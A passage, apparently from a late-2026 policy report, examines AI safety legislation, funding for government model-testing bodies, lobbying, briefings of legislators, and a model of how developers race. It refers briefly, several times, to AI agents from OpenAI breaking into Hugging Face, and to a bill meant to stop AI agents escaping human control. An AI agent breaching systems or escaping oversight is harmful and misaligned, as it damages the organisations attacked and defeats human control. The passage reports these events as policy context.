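| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Bar superintelligence; pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists |
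| AI safety board | Warner, Schatz and Kim (all D) | Create a permanent board in the Commerce Department |

With 56 Senate seats after the elections, up from 47, the Democrats need four Republican votes to reach 60 instead of 13. Three of the five proposals in the table already have a Republican sponsor, and Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. That is a considerable change for Cruz, who wrote the 2025 ban, although he could support a weak bill with strong preemption and still be consistent with that statement.

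Trump's veto is the larger obstacle. He said after Schumer's win that both sides wanted to make deals, but did not name AI as a subject. A president who signs a voluntary accord on audits might accept a law that makes them compulsory, particularly if it also gives him the national framework he has asked for. He might equally say that the accord has made a law unnecessary. Opponents also have the simpler task, since they need to stop a bill only once, in either chamber or at the White House.

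By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these measures. The Senate had voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to take up a bipartisan energy bill that includes protections for electricity customers against data center costs, but it had not held a final vote. The defense act of December 2025 requires intelligence agencies to evaluate the safety and performance of the AI models they use, but this requirement does not apply to the models' developers. States may act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and have won full control of six more state governments.

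### Europe and the United Kingdom

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom has a president hostile to AI rules or super PACs that campaign against the politicians who write them. Germans and Britons both preferred safety to innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. If broad public support were enough to produce stricter rules, both governments should have moved steadily toward them.

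The EU passed a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. That was true, but companies had also lobbied for more time, and Culpepper would expect business to prevail on a subject as technical as when these duties start. Few voters had heard of the postponed duties. The amending law also banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, a harm that most people can understand immediately.

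The British case is harder to explain by obstacles in the political system. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the party then won a House of Commons majority large enough to pass most of what it wanted. Yet the government's AI update of September 7, 2026, listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The public favored regulation, but ministers faced no election in which anyone was likely to lose a seat over frontier AI, and the next general election need not take place until 2029.

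## Government money for AI safety

Britain has no law on frontier AI, but its government spends several times as much as the American government on testing frontier models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI, the US testing center, had about $15 million in 2026. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, had almost six times as much. A government can test models without forcing developers to do anything, so it can fund safety work even while its plans for regulation have stalled.

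### Why a government might pay

A company that finds a way to make AI models safer often can't keep the benefit to itself. Rivals can copy a published method, and a lower risk of catastrophe helps people who never buy the company's products. Economists call something a public good if it is hard to keep people from using it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Companies tend to spend too little on public goods because they pay the full cost but gain only part of the benefit.

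Suppose a research project would cost a company $10 million. It would save the company $4 million by preventing failures in its own products, and it would be worth $20 million to rivals and the public. The total benefit of $24 million is more than twice the cost, but the company would lose $6 million on the project. A government grant of slightly more than $6 million would change the company's decision and leave society better off. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI.

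The argument for government funding is weaker for safety work that customers will pay for. A bank won't buy a model that leaks its data, so developers already have a good reason to fix leaks. OpenAI's researchers also spent much more time on safety during 2026 without a subsidy. The shortfall in safety work is probably largest where a failure would mostly hurt people other than the developer and its customers.

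Public money can also keep testers independent of the companies they test. A company that pays its own tester can pick a lenient one. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit or dismiss the outside firms whose evaluations they promote. Car makers can't do that to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards.

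Others think developers should pay, since they create the risk and earn the profits. The US government already funds some agencies through fees. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the spending bill that covers CAISI's parent agency, includes an estimate that the Patent and Trademark Office will collect $5.16 billion in fees and need nothing from general taxation. A similar fee on frontier developers could pay for testing without letting any of them choose the tester or withhold payment after a bad report. An agency that depended on fees from a few companies might still hesitate to block their products. Fees would also suit testing better than basic research, because it is hard to work out whom to bill for a discovery that everyone can use.

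Government testing can add to the testing that companies already do, which partly answers the separate objection that it duplicates their work. Developers do have the models, the chips and most of the specialists. But Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI, and the companies had little reason to credit an outside tester with flaws they had already found. The same documents list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI, so government testing doesn't always add something.

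### Safety money and other AI money

Governments often announce one large figure for AI spending, and most of it usually has little to do with safety. Safety research looks for new ways to understand and control AI systems. Model testing checks what a particular system can do and how it fails. General AI spending funds building or using AI.

In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The administration has also requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure as part of its defense plans (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). That request is 4,600 times CAISI's annual appropriation. Some of the money may make military systems more reliable, but its main purpose is to give the government more AI.

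CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to MeriTalk. The rest pays for work such as measurement science, some of which may help safety researchers. Counting the whole $55 million as safety funding would overstate what the government spends on testing frontier models.

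University research is the hardest to classify because safety research is scattered among the grants of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest federal funder of university computer science. The Trump administration asked for $4.0 billion for the NSF in 2027, a cut of $4.8 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). It also asked for an extra $16 million for CAISI. If even half a percent of the money cut from the NSF would have gone to AI safety, the field would lose $24 million, more than CAISI would gain. Congress rejected a similar cut a year earlier, so this one may never happen.

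### One line in the American budget

Congress normally spends money in two steps. An authorization law creates a program and may cap its annual funding. An appropriations law then provides the money, usually for one year at a time. A program with only an authorization has no money to spend. By contrast, Congress funds CAISI every year even though no law sets out its duties.

The US fiscal year starts on October 1, but Congress often finishes its spending bills months later. The bill that funds CAISI for fiscal 2026 passed the House by 397 to 28 on January 8, 2026, and the Senate by 82 to 15 a week later, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Trump signed it on January 23, nearly four months into the fiscal year. James (2026) calculates in *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for CJS* that the act provides $82.6 billion for the Commerce and Justice departments and the science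 agencies. CAISI received about one dollar in every 8,300 of that total.

Congress put CAISI's figure in an explanatory statement that accompanied the bill. The statement directs NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research, including up to $10 million through CAISI, so NIST could have given the center less than $10 million. CAISI also received $10 million in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The $15 million that Transformer reports for 2026 includes $5 million from a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

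In April 2026, Trump asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million for fiscal 2027. The request also included 34 new AI positions at NIST, but it would have cut NIST as a whole by more than half.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its own bill in May in a 32–28 party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). The bill would undo slightly less than half of Trump's proposed cut to NIST. It gives NIST's main research account $1 billion, but $275 million of that goes to local projects that individual members requested. The remaining $725 million is $119 million less than before, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The NIST paragraphs of the bill set no separate sum for CAISI, so any increase for CAISI would have to come out of a smaller pool.

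The Senate was further behind, with its appropriations committee releasing a draft on November 12, 2026. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and two other agencies in general terms. By November 30, the House had passed three of the 12 annual spending bills, the Senate had passed none, and none had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

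When Congress misses its budget deadline, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded at roughly the previous year's level. The one in force in early December was due to expire on December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that lawmakers were discussing another that would last until February or March, and that the White House had suggested March 31. If it lasted until March 31, CAISI would spend half of fiscal 2027 on a budget that Congress had settled six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

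The White House can ask for exceptions, which officials call anomalies, in a stopgap law. News reports of its November list mention missile defense, submarines, a moon program, wildfires and hemp products. They don't mention AI testing, though the full list may include smaller items that the reports left out.

California Republican Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI's duties into law and authorize $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 through 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. According to Transformer, the figure was also low because House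 appropriators had set a $20 million ceiling, which a procedural rule kept the bill from exceeding.

| Figure for CAISI | Dollars a year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to 10 million | Rate continues under the stopgap law |
| H.R. 9363 | 20 million | Through committee, not law |
| Trump's fiscal 2027 request | 27 million | No decision by Congress |
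| Obernolte's estimate | About 100 million | Amendment withdrawn |

H.R. 9363 authorizes less than Trump requested. Even if the bill becomes law, appropriators could give the center less than $20 million.

### Britain and other countries

Estimates of the funding gap between CAISI and UK AISI differ, mostly because they count CAISI's money differently. The Associated Press calculates that CAISI's $10 million appropriation is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, implying a budget of about $80 million. Transformer's figures, which include the loan, imply slightly less than $90 million. The United Kingdom has about 69 million people and the United States about 340 million, so the British government spends roughly $1.20 per person on its institute and the American government about 3 cents on CAISI.

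UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and, on Transformer's figures, up to twice as much money per employee. The extra money can pay for computing power, higher salaries or outside research. Salaries matter because people who can test frontier models can earn much more at the companies that build them. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress that CAISI needs more resources partly to recruit such people for short periods in government.

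The British institute funds safety research as well as testing. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute and Anthropic, so the £15 million isn't purely British public spending. The partnership with Anthropic also shows how hard it is for UK AISI to stay independent, since it tests Anthropic's models.

In 2024, Canada's government announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute. That is about US$7 million a year, less than the US CAISI gets but several times as much per person. Canada has no company on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, so its government has less to test at home. Countries can benefit from each other's research, so the public-good problem also arises among governments, since each can leave the expensive work to others.

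The headline budgets of the European Union and Japan are harder to compare because they cover different kinds of work. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it also promotes the use of AI, so only part of its budget pays for safety. Japan set up its institute inside an existing government agency for information technology, so the two can share staff and offices.

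### What moved the money

CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years while most Americans told pollsters they wanted AI regulated, so voters seem to have had little direct influence on the amount. Trump requested $27 million in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face breach and seven months before the midterms, so neither event can explain the request.

The administration's stated reasons were security and competition with other countries. It wanted CAISI to find national security threats in American and foreign AI systems and to promote American dominance of the market. Congress had used similar reasoning for fiscal 2026, when it directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* likewise describes H.R. 9363 as a way to assess national and economic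 security risks. The reasons given in budget documents may not be officials' real motives, but they suggest that officials expected security to persuade Congress more than public worry would.

Obernolte wrote the bill and asked for five times the amount it contained. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, said she would have supported his amendment. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure. But none of the three could appropriate the money, because a different committee has that power.

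The Hugging Face breach gave supporters of more funding for CAISI a new argument. On July 22, the day after OpenAI took responsibility, Obernolte told Kratsios at a hearing that the attack showed how urgent CAISI's mission was. Kratsios agreed that the center could use more resources. OpenAI also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money. A company may sincerely want competent government testers and also prefer voluntary testing to binding rules. By early December, the breach had not led to a larger appropriation for CAISI.

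The election may matter more in 2027. Patty Murray of Washington and Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, both Democrats, are in line to lead the two appropriations committees from January. Murray wants a short stopgap so that the new Congress can write the 2027 bills, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Neither should be much of an obstacle to money for CAISI, since Trump has already asked for almost three times the current amount. But the increase could be held up in a bill that the parties are fighting over for other reasons, such as the war with Iran.

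In Britain, ministers made the decision to fund AI safety. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government put an initial £100 million into UK AISI's predecessor in 2023, when few voters would have named AI as a priority. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election and changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. A British government with a majority can count on Parliament to approve its budget, so the institute's funding doesn't depend on agreement between rival parties.

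The surveys described earlier asked about rules, testing and the pace of AI development, not about how much the government should spend on safety. People who want independent tests may expect the companies to pay for them. A question like Wlezien's, about whether the government spends too much or too little, would be more useful. A budget increase might not change voters' demands much, since people mostly don't react to spending on single programs and few Americans would notice if CAISI's cost rose from 3 to 8 cents per person. Legislators would therefore gain or lose little support from voters by increasing the budget.

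### What CAISI could do with it

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent leader in early November.

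In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. Two months earlier it had asked Congress for $5 million for work that included publishing such assessments. Even if Congress grants the full request, the public might learn nothing about what the center finds.

CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence even inside the government. It tested one of Anthropic's models days before the administration used export controls to take the model offline. Transformer reports that the test results had little effect on that decision, which came out of a power struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary. No law requires federal officials or AI companies to act on what CAISI finds. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety work, which may make Transformer sympathetic to strengthening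 CAISI. But the Associated Press also reports the turnover of directors and the halt to publishing.

UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it appears to have more influence. Access to decision-makers can partly make up for a lack of legal authority, and UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. UK AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

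CAISI may now be getting more of that access. By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. Supporters of closer ties told the Associated Press that the center could gain prominence and perhaps money. Critics feared that the White House might change or bury findings to please the technology industry.

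Both outcomes are possible, and without published assessments it will be hard to tell which has occurred. If CAISI warned that a model was dangerous and the White House ignored the warning, Congress and the public might not find out. The government has good reason to keep details of an unfixed vulnerability secret, since attackers could use them, but that doesn't justify withholding every report or the fact that a test took place.

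H.R. 9363 would make CAISI harder to abolish by putting it into law, but companies' cooperation would remain voluntary. Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would go further by moving the center out of NIST and letting it license private auditors. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. A legal duty to publish a summary of each assessment would cost far less than the $16 million increase Trump requested and would let Congress judge whether the center was worth the money.

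## Informing and persuading policymakers

Before Congress can raise CAISI's budget or make the center publish its findings, someone has to persuade a member to put those changes in a bill. Voters, scientists and company lobbyists can all try. They will probably start by asking for a short meeting, which is more likely to be with an aide than with the member.

### From a meeting to a bill

A request to meet a member of Congress usually goes to the office's scheduler, who recommends which meetings to accept. The chief of staff is the most senior aide, followed by the legislative director. Legislative assistants handle particular policy areas, while most staff in the home district help constituents and rarely work on policy. On a technical subject such as model testing, a legislative assistant may be more useful to meet than the member, because assistants have more time to read a draft and find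 its faults.

Access to members of Congress is valuable mainly because, according to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, it can lead to influence over the drafting of bills and over markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill. Members have little time, so they favor visitors who can offer help with re-election or useful information about policy. A charity can't donate to campaigns, so it has to rely on information and on supporters who vote.

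People who visit a legislator also need a specific request. The legislator can cosponsor a particular bill, question an official at a hearing, write to an agency or sign a public statement. A signature is probably the easiest to get, but it commits the legislator to the least.

A bill normally goes to the committee that covers its subject, and the chair decides whether the committee votes on it. A chair can also advance text that few members have read. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, chairs the House committee that produced the ten-year ban on state AI laws. He admitted that "we didn't socialize it" enough among fellow Republicans, as Mueller (2025) reported in *Top Republican casts doubt on future of megabill's 10-year AI regulatory ban*. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the whole bill without fully digesting the ban.

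Sponsors can also attach a proposal to a bill that is almost certain to pass, which Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) describes as a common strategy. Supporters of preemption tried this with the defense bill. The Senate can also pass a bill immediately if no senator objects. Louisiana Republican John Kennedy tried this in September 2026 with a bill to stop AI agents escaping human control, but Kentucky Republican Rand Paul objected, according to the Korean news report *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (SBS, 2026).

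In Britain, members of Parliament can ask the government questions, propose amendments to a bill or introduce a bill of their own. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has been involved in all three.

- **A question.** On January 8, 2026, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, asked the government how it was keeping advanced AI controllable. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces. The House of Lords Library also wrote a background briefing for the debate, so peers who had never met ControlAI could read about loss of control.
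- **An amendment.** Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored an amendment on catastrophic AI risk, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment. The House of Commons had not considered it when the assessment appeared.
- **A bill.** ControlAI drafted a bill against superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time.

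### Experiments on legislators

Advocates tend to approach legislators who are likely to agree with them, so a favorable vote after a meeting may have nothing to do with the meeting. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators to contact.

In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session. They then gave half of the state's legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. This suggests that politicians' errors about public opinion come partly from poor information, and that better information can change votes.

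The legislators who got the results may have shared them with colleagues, which would make the two halves vote more alike and hide part of the effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, allowed for this and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large. But Coppock (2016) corrected the paper because a coding error had made some of its results wrong, so the larger estimate is not safe to use.

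Daniel Bergan tested the effect of direct pressure from voters by randomizing which New Hampshire state legislators received emails about workplace smoking from an interest group's supporters. *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009) calls the effect on legislators "substantial". He and Rick Cole later ran a similar experiment in Michigan, using phone calls about a school bullying bill. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators who received at least one call were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The effect did not depend on the legislator's party or on how competitive the district was.

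These effects may be smaller in Congress. *Writing Your Representatives* points out that its members represent many more people and receive more mail than state legislators do. Emails have also become less informative. A group can now send 10,000 for about the cost of 100, and *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that the resulting volume of form letters has forced staff to find new ways to interpret them. An office probably learns more from a personal letter about a voter's own experience than from another copy of a campaign's text.

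Money can affect who gets a meeting. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, describes an experiment from the summer of 2013, when the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. The group randomly varied a few words in the request, telling 127 offices that the visitors were "local constituents" and 64 that they were "local campaign donors". All the visitors had donated to some campaign, but the group did not say whose.

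| Who agreed to meet them | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 56.7% | 51.6% |

The donor label got visitors meetings with more senior people, but it didn't make a meeting more likely. The top row represents only three offices in the constituent group and eight in the donor group, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, though chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (*p* < 0.01). The experiment also provides little evidence about votes, because Congress never voted on the bill. Only nine members cosponsored it during the study, and the share was the same in both groups.

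Donors' advantage in getting access to officials may not extend to every kind of request. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no evidence that US municipalities favored donors who requested public records. Officials have a legal duty to answer such requests, but a chief of staff can decline any meeting.

All these experiments are of limited use to an AI safety group. A legislator who hears from voters about workplace smoking already understands what a yes vote would do, but is less likely to understand the effects of a bill on AI audits. The experiments also measured meetings or votes soon after the contact, while a briefing on AI might affect how a legislator responds to an incident two years later.

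Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, come closer to testing expert advice. In four experiments in two state legislatures, they found that lobbying had no effect on legislators' positions. An expert might still influence a bill's wording, which would not show up in a count of supporters. But the result is a reason to doubt that a clear explanation will usually change a legislator's mind.

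### What briefings on AI have achieved

Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023. Many felt poorly informed about AI, while a majority supported government oversight of it. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and support among Republican officials grew from a minority to a majority. The surveys did not cover members of Congress, and they took place long before the break-in at Hugging Face.

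ControlAI has tried to fill such gaps by briefing British legislators one at a time, then asking each to publicly support binding regulation. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says she briefed more than 70 between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about the same share were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Two ControlAI staff led most of the meetings. Her total later passed 140, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. ControlAI now says that the organization as a whole has briefed more than 150 lawmakers, as well as the prime minister's office.

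The number of briefings is self-reported, but the campaign's supporters have backed it by name. In *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, Friedman (2025) reported that the campaign had more than 100 supporters by December 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 by July 2026. The supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

Comparing the two counts doesn't give a success rate. Some supporters may have signed without a briefing, and legislators who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation. ControlAI's roughly 50,000 British subscribers have also sent more than 10,000 emails, so nobody can tell how much the meetings contributed. ControlAI could find out by inviting legislators in a random order and checking whether those invited first were more likely to sign. The campaign has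 clearly got superintelligence discussed in Parliament, but it has not persuaded the government to introduce a frontier AI bill.

US Senator Bernie Sanders convened a private briefing at the Capitol on September 16, 2026. The main speaker was Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists two other speakers: Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (HuffPost Greece, 2026) notes that the event produced no transcript or sworn testimony because it was a briefing and not a hearing. The public therefore knows only what participants told reporters.

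Hinton said that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to create safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Sanders had billed the event as bipartisan, according to Curi's *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (2026), but almost everyone who came was a Democrat, and Kennedy was the only Republican.

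It is hard to find any effect of the briefing on legislation. By September 4, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, had announced their bill to ban superintelligence, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). The House kill switch bill dated from July. Senior senators from both parties were discussing catastrophic risk again, but SBS attributes those talks to the Hugging Face breach.

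An earlier briefing also raised concern without producing a law. In July 2023, intelligence and defense officials gave senators their first classified briefing on AI. The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing* quotes Kennedy saying that AI could make life better, "if it doesn't kill us first." Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, left more worried than ever but saw no consensus on a bill. Three years later, Kennedy was still worried and Congress had not passed a frontier AI law.

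A fellowship can give a congressional office expertise for longer than a briefing can. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. TechCongress places technologists there, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who specialize in emerging technology. A fellow typically works in an office for about a year, paid by an outside funder, and can check a lobbyist's claim the day it arrives. Fellows' effect on policy is hard to measure because the offices that ask for an AI specialist are probably already interested in AI.

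### Company lobbying

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, calculates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. That was 61% more than in the same months of 2025, and three quarters of CAISI's annual funding from Congress. The companies' own headline figures total $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains that the totals differ because Nvidia reports its spending under a different legal definition of lobbying.

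| Company | Reported lobbying, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million |
| Apple | $3.1 million |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million |

The Meta figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the Apple figure from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Larger technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI specialists, though much of that lobbying is on other subjects. Apple, for example, lobbied on tariffs and on bills that would make app stores check users' ages.

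More than a quarter of federal lobbyists, 3,570 people, worked on AI in 2025, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), which relies on a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen. This overstates how many people lobby on AI safety, because Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles even once during the year. Software and services companies employed only 30% of these lobbyists. Many of the others represented industries such as health care and finance, which mostly buy AI and may want developers to bear more of the liability when it fails.

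Lobbying can inform legislators when they have some way to check lobbyists' claims. Suppose a committee considers ten rules, four of which would be very expensive to follow. If a company complains about all ten, its complaints are useless, because the chance that any one is justified is still four in ten. But if the company expects to lose access when someone catches it exaggerating, it may complain only about the four expensive rules and one of the cheap ones. A complaint then raises the chance that a rule is very expensive from four in ten to four in five.

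Policymakers can check some of a lobbyist's claims by hearing from opponents. For example, Anthropic and Nvidia both lobby on export controls, but Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China while Nvidia wants to sell there. An office that hears from both can ask each to respond to the other's claims. Technical staff can also check claims, but Congress has had fewer of its own since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

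Capture means that officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. The risk is highest when only one side attends the meetings, officials can't test its claims, and they hope for donations or jobs from it later. Capture doesn't always lead to weak rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear about AI to get this kind of regulation. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would exempt smaller developers from its main duties, so it seems poorly suited to keeping them out.

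Spending alone can't show whether lobbying informed or captured policymakers. Lawmakers dropped limits on chip exports from the defense bill for fiscal 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*. Nvidia had lobbied for this result, but Trump also wanted to allow the exports. It would be stronger evidence of capture if an official adopted a company's claim after independent experts had shown it to be wrong.

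### Objections to advocacy

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." Public First spent more on the midterms than its opponents did, and much AI safety work depends on a few rich donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also paid for Horizon fellows, some of whom worked on AI policy in Senate offices. Politico criticized the arrangement in 2023, partly because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

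Advocates can answer that a charity doesn't profit from the rules it recommends and that without outside money only the companies would have experts in Washington. That is a good argument for charities to fund experts, though a weak reason for legislators to trust those experts automatically. A donor with strong beliefs about which dangers matter can fund only people who share those beliefs. Legislators should know who pays an adviser, whichever side the adviser is on.

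Alarming predictions can also damage the credibility of those who make them. In 2016 Hinton said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training for the job, but hospitals still employ radiologists. His warning to Congress was about how long legislators have to act, but many listeners will remember it as a date for disaster. If September 2027 passes quietly, a lobbyist will be able to quote the warning as a failed prediction. Advocates who describe what AI agents did to Hugging Face risk less credibility, because anyone can check the published reports. But a warning that leaves out the worst outcomes may give legislators no reason to hurry.

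The guest list at Hinton's briefing illustrates another danger, that people will come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause. Sanders, one of the country's best-known progressives, hosted the briefing seven weeks before an election. Republicans may have stayed away because of the host, the date or a lack of interest. In 2023, Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, said that AI didn't feel "particularly partisan," and it still doesn't divide the parties neatly. The day before Hinton's briefing, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, both called for limits on AI in separate appearances at a Washington event, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Safety groups could reduce the risk by asking a Republican to host the next briefing.

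Legislators who understand the warnings may also decide to race harder. Mike Johnson, then the Republican speaker of the House, called AI "serious" in September 2026 but ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. In Britain, Oxford researchers told MPs in July that the country couldn't rely on continued access to the most advanced AI (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). A parliamentary committee published a similar warning the next day and called for a clearer strategy on technological sovereignty. A government could follow that advice by building more powerful AI at home.

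Advocates can't prevent this by staying silent, because companies already tell legislators how powerful their models are. They can at least explain that winning a race doesn't help if nobody can control the winner's system, and bring proposals for mutual limits as well as warnings. That may not be enough even for a sympathetic listener. After the September briefing, Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity deserved to be taken seriously, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution.

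## Why developers and states race, and what would stop them

Companies say they don't slow down alone because they are afraid of falling behind, which is much the same reason Mike Johnson gave for ruling out a moratorium. A simple mathematical model shows how that fear can lead rivals to take risks that none of them wants.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

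A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) measures how much it dislikes a rival winning. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

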